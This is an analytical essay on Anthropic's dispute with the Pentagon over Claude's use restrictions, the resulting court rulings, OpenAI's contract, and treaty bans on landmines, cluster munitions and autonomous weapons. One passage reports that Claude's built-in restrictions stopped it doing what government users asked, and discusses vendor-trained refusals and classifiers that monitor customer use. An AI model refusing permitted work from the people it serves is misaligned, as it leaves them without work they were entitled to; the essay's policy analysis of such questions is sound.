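Anthropic tried selling its Claude AI models with conditions on their use. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

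In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two restrictions. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, but it objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Only the objection to weapons could therefore lapse once models became reliable enough.

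The restrictions were also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply. It had apparently considered allowing exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. Such a call would be a questionable form of human control, because the person who answered would probably know much less about the target than the operator.

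Anthropic would have remained a military supplier on these terms. The appeals court mentioned media reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use. A condition on autonomous weapons doesn't prevent a firm from supporting a raid, whatever the firm thinks of it.

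### Why the Pentagon refused

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The provision applies the existing-law view to contracts by barring suppliers from adding limits beyond those the law sets.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over two restrictions that neither thought were stopping anything at the time. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement". Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its bans on these two uses had not affected a single government mission.

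The main objection was about who makes military decisions, with Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president, so a firm whose product the military could not replace might have more influence over defence than it should. This worry is much less persuasive when the military can buy from someone else, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Amodei had also publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

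The Pentagon also feared that Claude would fail during an operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a fight. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it, and the government did not contradict this. The government had a better argument about later versions. At a hearing in May, its lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An army that plans around one model has reason to worry about what the supplier will prohibit next year, though a contract could fix the restrictions in advance.

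### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The designation would mean treating Claude as a danger to national security, while using the Act would mean treating it as essential.

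Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated the company under two laws that let the government keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems. A designation goes further than a decision not to buy, because it also stops other contractors from using the product in their work for the Pentagon.

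Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement power that Congress created after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
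| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A later chance to respond was enough |
| Outcome | The court struck down the designation | The designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied partly on how the Pentagon behaved. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". People do not usually negotiate like this with a company they believe will sabotage them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she did not say the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's conditions, and her order describes the department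 as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The appeals court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship and acted only when the negotiations failed. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of its refusal rather than its advocacy. This explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but less well why Hegseth told contractors to cut even their unrelated ties to Anthropic. That order, however, was at issue in the California case.

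The majority's reading of the 2018 law matters more to other suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) adds that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

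A customer can ignore a condition that exists only on paper without the supplier finding out. The supplier can enforce the condition by training the model to refuse requests that violate it, but the government can then call this a manipulation that denies a function. On the majority's reading, enforcing human control more effectively strengthens the legal case for excluding the supplier.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that under a broader reading, whichever firm replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

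On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

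### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it too had red lines, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lists one as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

The clause published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows the Department to use the system for all lawful purposes. It adds that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law, regulation or policy requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause doesn't either.

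The relevant policy is mainly Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites and which requires only "appropriate" human judgement. If senior officials approved the hypothetical loitering munition with its autonomous mode, the Pentagon could argue that its policy does not require human control in that mode, and that the clause therefore permits OpenAI's technology to direct the munition. Anthropic's condition would have prohibited this use whatever the officials decided.

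OpenAI claimed that its contract locked in the current rules on autonomous weapons, so later policy changes would not loosen the contract's restriction. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this appears to be wrong. If they are right, the Pentagon could relax the restriction by rewriting its own directive.

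OpenAI's technical arrangements may restrain the Pentagon more than the clause does. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. A munition whose radio link is jammed cannot reach a model in a data centre, so the model cannot guide it after the link is lost, which is the use for which armies most want autonomy. The arrangement doesn't prevent the military from using a model beforehand to choose targets or plan an attack. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers that screen how customers use a model, and says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

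This gives OpenAI more ability to interfere with its product than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see or change its model after delivering it, whereas OpenAI can keep updating the software around its model. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI after calling Anthropic's lesser power a threat to national security. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared most about the wording of the contract.

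A presidential memo issued in June may also make the arrangement less secure. It barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on without the government's prior approval, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). If officials applied this rule to classifiers, OpenAI would need the government's approval to tighten its checks on how the government uses its models.

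### A real constraint or a replaceable supplier

The dispute suggests that a control condition is a real constraint, since the government would hardly have threatened and blacklisted a useful supplier over words that made no difference. If the Pentagon had no plans for either prohibited use, it could have signed and lost nothing immediately. It refused, so it evidently valued the freedom to change its mind.

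The Pentagon accepted the language of human control from OpenAI when it could decide what that language meant, but rejected it from Anthropic when it lacked that power. This counts against the structural critics' expectation that arms buyers will happily adopt such language. Campaigners could reasonably infer that a condition is worth fighting for only if someone other than the military interprets it.

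The other conclusion is that the condition achieved very little, because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. The switch took about seven months and probably caused some disruption, but there is no sign that it made the Pentagon give up any weapon or operation.

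A condition works best when every capable supplier insists on it. Suppose five firms could do a job, and each has an 80 percent chance of insisting on human control. If they decide independently, the chance that all five insist is about 33 percent. If the threat of a designation reduces each firm's chance to 50 percent, the chance that all five insist falls to about 3 percent. Real firms watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. One firm's public refusal might encourage others to refuse too, but they also learn from it that a large customer is looking for a new supplier.

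A supplier's leverage also depends on what it sells. Only a few companies can build a model as capable as Claude, but the munition doesn't need one. Its maker can train a much smaller network to recognise tanks, and many firms could supply that. Conditions from the leading AI companies would therefore matter more for software that plans operations or coordinates large groups of drones than for the weapon itself.

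The government's behaviour suggests that a firm has some protection when it offers something officials cannot easily get elsewhere. In April, while the designation under the 2018 law was in force, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. But these discussions did not make the Pentagon accept the condition on autonomous weapons.

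The structural critics would add that neither outcome reduces the supply of weapons. If Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would have had Claude for intelligence, cyber operations and planning, along with whatever autonomous weapons it built using other software. Since Anthropic lost, the same money can go to its competitors. A condition might also make military work easier to staff, because engineers who would refuse to build autonomous weapons may be comfortable with other military work once the company has promised to exclude those weapons.

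### What workers and investors have achieved

Worker refusal has been more effective at changing companies than at changing what armies can do. Google's employees got the company to give up a contract and make a written pledge, but they had no influence over Palantir, whose staff had joined a company that wanted military work. The engineers who refuse are also the most likely to leave, so a firm's remaining staff may object less the next time.

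In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic. Workers rarely defend a competitor in court, especially when their own employer stands to gain from its exclusion, and the brief shows that concern about these uses extends beyond one firm. It did not persuade the majority. A joint refusal by technical staff at several leading companies would be a much more serious problem for the Pentagon, which could not solve it by changing supplier. Such a refusal would be closer to the pledge WILPF wants from engineers, but workers at competing firms would find it hard to organise, and some think supplying the military is right.

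Workers have also pushed companies to enforce the conditions they already have. In September 2025, after staff protests and press reports about mass surveillance of Palestinians, Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. It could do this because the unit was using Microsoft's own servers. But the unit had reportedly already begun moving its data elsewhere, so the cutoff may have changed only where the surveillance took place.

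Divestment is weaker still in most cases. When an investor sells shares in an arms firm, somebody else buys them and the firm loses no money. The sale hurts the firm only if it makes new capital more expensive. Suppose the munition's maker needs $100 million for a factory, and divestment raises the annual return that investors demand from 10 percent to 10.5 percent, which costs the firm $500,000 a year. If it sells 2,000 munitions a year at $50,000 each, it can recover that cost by adding $250 to the price. Norway's oil fund, one of the world's largest investors, excluded Boeing in 2006 over its work on nuclear weapons, and Boeing continued that work.

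Textron, an American company that stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, is probably the most encouraging example for divestment campaigners. They had pressed banks and funds for years not to invest in such firms. But Textron cited weak orders and difficulty getting approval for foreign sales, so governments that had turned against the weapon probably did more than investors to end production.

Investors can also support a firm that sets conditions. A group that included foundations and advocates of ethical investment backed Anthropic in the appeals court. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. Even if that estimate is too high, the loss could far exceed the value of the Pentagon contract, which was at most $200 million. After seeing this, many shareholders in other AI companies will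 probably prefer a contract like OpenAI's.

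## Whether production could be banned instead

A firm that refuses to build a weapon can lose the order to a competitor, but a treaty binds every firm in the countries that join it. Most countries have accepted a production ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than half have accepted one on cluster munitions, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban in this way because an inspector can recognise a landmine, but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software lets it attack without approval.

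### What earlier treaties forbid

The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but states may still build and stockpile them. The 1996 amendments to the CCW's mine protocol mostly restrict how armies use mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) explains that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans production, use, stockpiling and transfer. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also bans all four.

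| Agreement | Bans use? | Bans production? | Bans stockpiling? | Bans transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (CCW, 1995) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mines (CCW, amended 1996) | Partly | No, but new anti-personnel mines must be detectable | No | Partly: no sales to armed groups, or of mines that nobody may use |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with four years to destroy stocks | Yes |
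| Cluster munitions (2008) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with eight years to destroy stocks | Yes |

The 1996 mine rules are the closest precedent for what the ICRC now proposes for autonomous weapons. They let armies keep the weapon and set no limit on how many are made, but they restrict where and for how long it stays active. Outside fenced, marked and guarded minefields, at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

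The cluster munitions ban also exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Some artillery shells that meet these conditions release two submunitions that search the ground below for a vehicle and fire at it without anyone's approval, which appears to make them autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. The states that banned the production of cluster munitions therefore deliberately exempted a weapon that relies on sensors to choose its target.

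### What happened to production

As far as Mines Action Canada can confirm, no party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions has made, used or transferred the weapons since joining. The organization reports that 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. These were all the stocks the parties had reported, according to a conference paper of the convention (2026). By September 2025, 18 countries had stopped making the weapons (UN News, 2025), and all except Argentina had joined the treaty.

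Production of cluster munitions continues outside the treaty that bans them. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that the treaty has 112 parties and that 18 countries outside it make cluster munitions, could make them or have not ruled out making them. There was recent evidence of production in nine of the 18: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea.

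Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. Textron's exit from the business therefore reduced supply only until the Pentagon found a foreign factory. A treaty banning production would have prevented the contract if both countries had joined it.

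The landmine figures are similar but larger. Landmine Monitor (2025), a yearly report by campaigners for the ban, reports that 94 parties had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries once made these mines. The Monitor now lists 12, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. The United States has never joined the treaty but is not on the list, which suggests that a ban can sometimes influence countries outside it.

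These numbers probably overstate the treaties' effect. Countries that expected to need a weapon were less likely to join, and some members would have stopped making it anyway. But it seems unlikely that so many governments would have paid to destroy tens of millions of working mines if no treaty had required it.

Five states have also left the landmine ban, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025). No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, in March 2025.

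The landmine treaty's members now number 162, including three countries that joined recently, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine-clearance charity MAG. About 35 countries remain outside the treaty. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this to new production and acquisition as well as new use.

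In October, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported that the Finnish government was moving to restart domestic production of the mines. Finland had announced its withdrawal from the ban in April 2025, so it was still preparing to produce them a year and a half later. The ban did not stop Finland from changing its mind, but because of it Finland had to start again without a stockpile or a production line.

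### Whether the early restrictions on mines helped

Supporters of the incremental view can describe the landmine ban as the result of a series of steps. States agreed weak rules in 1980 and revised them at a review conference in 1995 and 1996, where campaigners, doctors and mine-clearance experts could lobby every major government at once. The amended protocol disappointed so many of those involved that, five months later, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it. On this reading, the restrictions made mines a subject for international law, and their failure showed that only a ban would work.

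A structural critic would point out that the 1980 rules were in place for 16 years while armies and rebels mined large parts of Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. States negotiated the ban outside the CCW, at the urging of campaigners who had sought a total ban since the early 1990s. The restrictions also gave reluctant states an alternative to the ban. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States joined the amended protocol but not the ban, and can describe their mines as lawful and regulated.

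The dates fit both accounts, and there is no way to know what would have happened in the 1980s without the first protocol. The step-by-step account is right that the talks helped, but they seem to have helped mainly because they failed publicly. The critical account probably exaggerates the effect on the five holdouts, which had military reasons to keep mines and might have rejected a ban anyway. It does show that the rule on use did not lead to a production ban by itself, and that a separate campaign had to keep asking for one.

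A second case, cluster munitions, shows that states can ban a weapon without first agreeing to restrict it. In November 2006 a CCW conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway then started its own process, and states adopted a complete ban in May 2008.

Three years later the United States and other military powers proposed a weaker CCW protocol, which would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let armies keep many newer ones. The United States said this would have taken more than two million of its own out of use. About fifty states rejected the proposal, largely because it would have given legal approval to weapons that most of them had just banned. They did so even though the old munitions would remain legal for countries outside the convention.

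These states could refuse because they already had a better treaty. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no such treaty, which may be why they accepted the weakened Geneva text in September as a basis for negotiations. They also have less to show the public. Landmine campaigners could introduce delegates to people who had lost legs, but a person injured by an autonomous weapon may never learn what kind of weapon it was, and the army that used it might keep no record.

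### The charge that bans legitimise the rest of the arms trade

Neil Cooper, a scholar of arms control, thinks even successful bans have a hidden drawback. In *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization* (2011), he argues that campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions stigmatized a few weapons while governments went on treating the trade in major conventional weapons as normal. Precision weapons benefit in particular, because they look humane beside a weapon that maims children years after a war. The cluster munitions ban's exemption for sensor-guided submunitions fits his argument.

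Anna Stavrianakis makes a related criticism of the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013. The treaty forbids states to export weapons they know the buyer would use for genocide or certain war crimes, and requires them to assess other risks before approving a sale. In *Legitimising Liberal Militarism* (2016), she argues that the treaty helps Western exporters present their own sales as responsible and attribute the problem to illicit trade and badly governed countries. The preamble partly supports her argument, since it recognises states' "legitimate political, security, economic and commercial interests" in the trade.

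Britain, for example, had joined the treaty but still sold arms to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, repeatedly citing its strict licensing system in defence of the sales. In 2019 campaigners used the licensing rules to challenge the sales, and the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully because it had not assessed whether earlier Saudi strikes broke humanitarian law. Britain stopped granting new licences for arms for use in the war. A year later the government completed the missing assessment, described possible violations as isolated incidents, and used that finding to justify granting licences again.

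If Cooper is right, his argument also counts against the ban that some critics of control requirements want. Suppose a treaty banned the production of autonomous weapons and the maker of the hypothetical loitering munition removed its autonomous mode. The firm could then advertise the munition as the humane alternative to a banned weapon, which would probably sell it better than compliance with a vague standard of human control. Anyone who opposes control requirements because they legitimise other weapons should worry about a narrow production ban for the same reason.

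The best reply is that governments bought huge numbers of tanks, jets and missiles long before the landmine ban and did not need it to justify those purchases. To show that the ban helped sales, Cooper and Stavrianakis would need to identify some that would have failed without it, as with the licensing hypothesis. Destroying 55 million mines also had benefits regardless of what happened to the market for jets.

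Stigma can also spread from one weapon to another. Several groups that campaigned against landmines went on to campaign against cluster munitions and then autonomous weapons, using the same contacts and methods. But each campaign has targeted one type of weapon, and none has tried to shrink the arms industry as a whole, as WILPF wants. Anyone who makes this reply can therefore defend bans as a way to protect people from particular weapons, but has to concede most of Cooper's point about the trade.

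### What an inspector could check

The landmine treaty already deals with a weapon that can be used with or without human control. A Claymore mine fires steel balls in one direction. A soldier can set it off by remote command, or attach a tripwire so that the victim sets it off. The treaty bans only mines that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, so members may keep Claymores as long as a soldier triggers them. The production ban therefore includes a small human control requirement, and members have mostly trusted each other not to attach tripwires.

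The same difficulty is worse for remotely piloted drones, because the maker can add an autonomous mode through a software update that leaves no visible trace. The table shows what inspectors could learn if a state let them into a depot of the hypothetical munitions set to approval mode.

| Feature | What an inspector could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of munitions | Count them and compare with factory records | Whether another depot exists |
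| Radio link | Open a munition and test the receiver | Whether it needs the link before it can strike |
| Processor | Identify the chip and its computing power | What software it will run next month |
| Installed software | Compare its digital fingerprint with an approved version | Whether the army holds another version elsewhere |
| Target profiles | Test the software on images of vehicles and people | Whether an update will add new profiles |
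| Past strikes | Examine records of who approved them | Whether the records are complete |

Suppose 5 percent of the 10,000 munitions in a depot carry banned software. If inspectors can read the software reliably and check 60 munitions at random during a visit, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that carries it. But if an update takes five minutes per munition, 50 technicians could convert the entire depot in about 17 hours after the inspectors leave, much less time than Finland will need to replace its mines. A production ban that allowed the approval-mode version would therefore give other countries almost no warning of a conversion.

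Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both physicists, propose checking how armies use the weapons instead. Their *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) would require each remotely operated weapon to keep a secure record of what the operator saw and ordered. To keep the record secret, the army would hand over only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data. If an investigator later asked about a particular strike, the army would have to produce a record that matched the code. Changing even one character of the record would change the code, so the army could not rewrite the record undetected.

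This could provide good evidence that a person approved a particular strike, but not that the person thought about it, and an army might fail to record some strikes. It also works only after an attack, so it verifies a human control requirement much better than a production ban. The use of this weapon may be easier to check than its production, which would weaken the argument for preferring a production ban because rules on use are unenforceable.

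States could make a ban easier to verify by basing it on hardware. They could, for example, ban any munition that searches for targets but has no radio receiver or cable, since no operator can approve its strikes. An inspector could check for these parts by opening the munition. The rule would miss munitions that have a receiver but can strike without using it. A limit on onboard computing power would cover more weapons, but the processor that lets a drone keep following a marked lorry after losing contact can probably also run software that finds lorries by itself. The limit would therefore remove a tracking feature that Ukraine's pilots rely on under jamming.

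A ban on all armed drones would be the easiest of these options to verify, because it wouldn't depend on what the software did. It would also address the complaint that firms can escape a ban by deleting an autonomous mode. But armies have built much of their current planning around drones, and they would have to give up remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones.

Perfect verification isn't always necessary. The laser, landmine and cluster munition agreements have no routine inspections, and compliance with them has been fairly good. However, Landmine Monitor reports that Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stocks by many years, and that in 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of using mines along their border, which Cambodia denied. Weak checks are enough when few members want the weapon, but they are a poor basis for banning one that members fear their enemies will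 use against them.

### The security dilemma

In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit produced a voluntary pledge to keep human oversight of military AI, assess its risks, test it and be open about how it informs decisions. Fewer than half the countries present signed, and the United States and China declined, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, a summary of an article by the legal scholar Mark Tsagas.

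The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. If both refrain, each gets a benefit of 3. If both build, each gets 1, because they spend more and are no safer. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and get 1 when they could have had 3 by refraining.

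Verification can change this. Suppose the rival might discover a violation early enough to build its own weapons, which would leave the cheater with 1 instead of 4. With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of early discovery exceeds one in three. A treaty could therefore work with quite poor inspections, provided that they find violations early. But if the violation is a software update, the rival might not discover it until the attack begins.

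The summit is weaker evidence for this dilemma than it seems. The pledge was not binding and would have put a signatory at almost no disadvantage in a war, so fear of military disadvantage can hardly be the only reason for refusing it. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States objects more generally to UN efforts to decide the future of AI, which it considers a violation of national sovereignty, and that it stayed away from UN talks on military AI in June 2026. China attended those talks and publicly favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but Just Security expects it to be cautious about anything that limits its current military advantages. Even so, governments that won't promise to test their systems are unlikely to agree to stop producing them.

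A country under attack has a stronger reason to refuse. Suppose it needs to destroy 300 howitzers and jamming cuts the link to 70 percent of its munitions before they find a target. If every munition that works destroys one howitzer, the country needs 1,000 munitions in approval mode and 300 in autonomous mode. At $50,000 each, that is $50 million or $15 million. A smaller country may be unable to afford the difference, and the invader may not have joined the treaty. In this example, a strict control requirement would also more than triple the maker's sales, an effect that neither supporters nor critics of such requirements seem to have considered.

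The treaty banning landmines has lost support among countries threatened by Russia. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it while at peace because they are near Russia. Ukraine cannot lawfully leave during the war, because a withdrawal takes six months and does not take effect while the country is fighting, as Human Rights Watch explains in *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). It has tried to suspend the treaty instead, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful, and there are signs that Ukrainian companies are making the banned mines. If a threatened country will abandon a ban on a simple and widely despised weapon, it will probably not accept one on a weapon it considers essential.

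But a defender usually fights on its own territory, so when its software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the farmer is often one of its own citizens. The defender may also have other ways around jamming, such as guiding weapons by fibre-optic cable. A cheap weapon that finds its own targets helps an invader too, and if both sides have it, the defender may be no better off than if neither did.

An exception for self-defence would not solve the problem. Almost every government at war claims to be defending itself, and no country can wait for an invasion before it designs a weapon, trains the software and builds a factory. A treaty that allowed production for emergencies would therefore have to allow it in peacetime too. States could instead ban the autonomous mode in peacetime and accept that a country under attack may install it, but the result would be roughly the same if they banned only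 the mode.

### Routes outside the CCW

The CCW's experts still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so states that want a production ban have reason to seek one outside the CCW. Bruun and colleagues identify two alternatives, the UN General Assembly or a separate process like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

The General Assembly decides by vote, and every UN member belongs to it. At informal consultations there in May 2025, 96 countries discussed subjects that the Geneva talks largely leave out, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. The Assembly has also taken up a blocked treaty before. When Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days.

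Most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, partly because the major military powers take part in it. Those powers stay because its consensus rule lets each of them block the result. Russia has said that any UN dialogue on military AI must work by consensus. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which the United States had already prevented from meeting formally on new technologies. Just Security suggests that a promise of consensus might draw in Russia and eventually the United States. But a consensus rule would also let any participating state block a production ban, which is the problem that led states to take the issue outside Geneva.

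Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in April 2027. Companies attend as well as governments, which could help with technical standards. But the summits produce voluntary pledges, and Russia is not invited. They might build support for a treaty without being a place to negotiate one.

A separate process could move fastest because the states that start it decide who takes part and what the treaty should cover. It would need a government willing to lead, as Canada and Norway did, and few of the largest producers would be likely to join. Similarly, 122 states voted for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

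A treaty that the main producers did not join could still affect them a little. The landmine and cluster munition bans forbid members to assist anyone in banned activities, and some governments take this to include investing in the manufacturers. Under a similar rule, if the hypothetical munition's infrared sensor came from a member state, a munition manufacturer in a non-member state would have to find another supplier. That might take weeks for a common part and much longer for a specialised one, so the effect would depend on whether countries with important component makers joined.

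The most feasible production ban would probably cover autonomous weapons designed to target people. Campaigners and the ICRC already want to prohibit their use, and fewer armies depend on them than on systems that shoot down missiles. States could add production, stockpiling and transfer to the proposed prohibition without changing its purpose. Inspectors would still struggle to detect a hidden target profile for people, but a firm in a member state could no longer openly advertise, export or raise money for such a weapon. Firms could still produce munitions that have no such profile.
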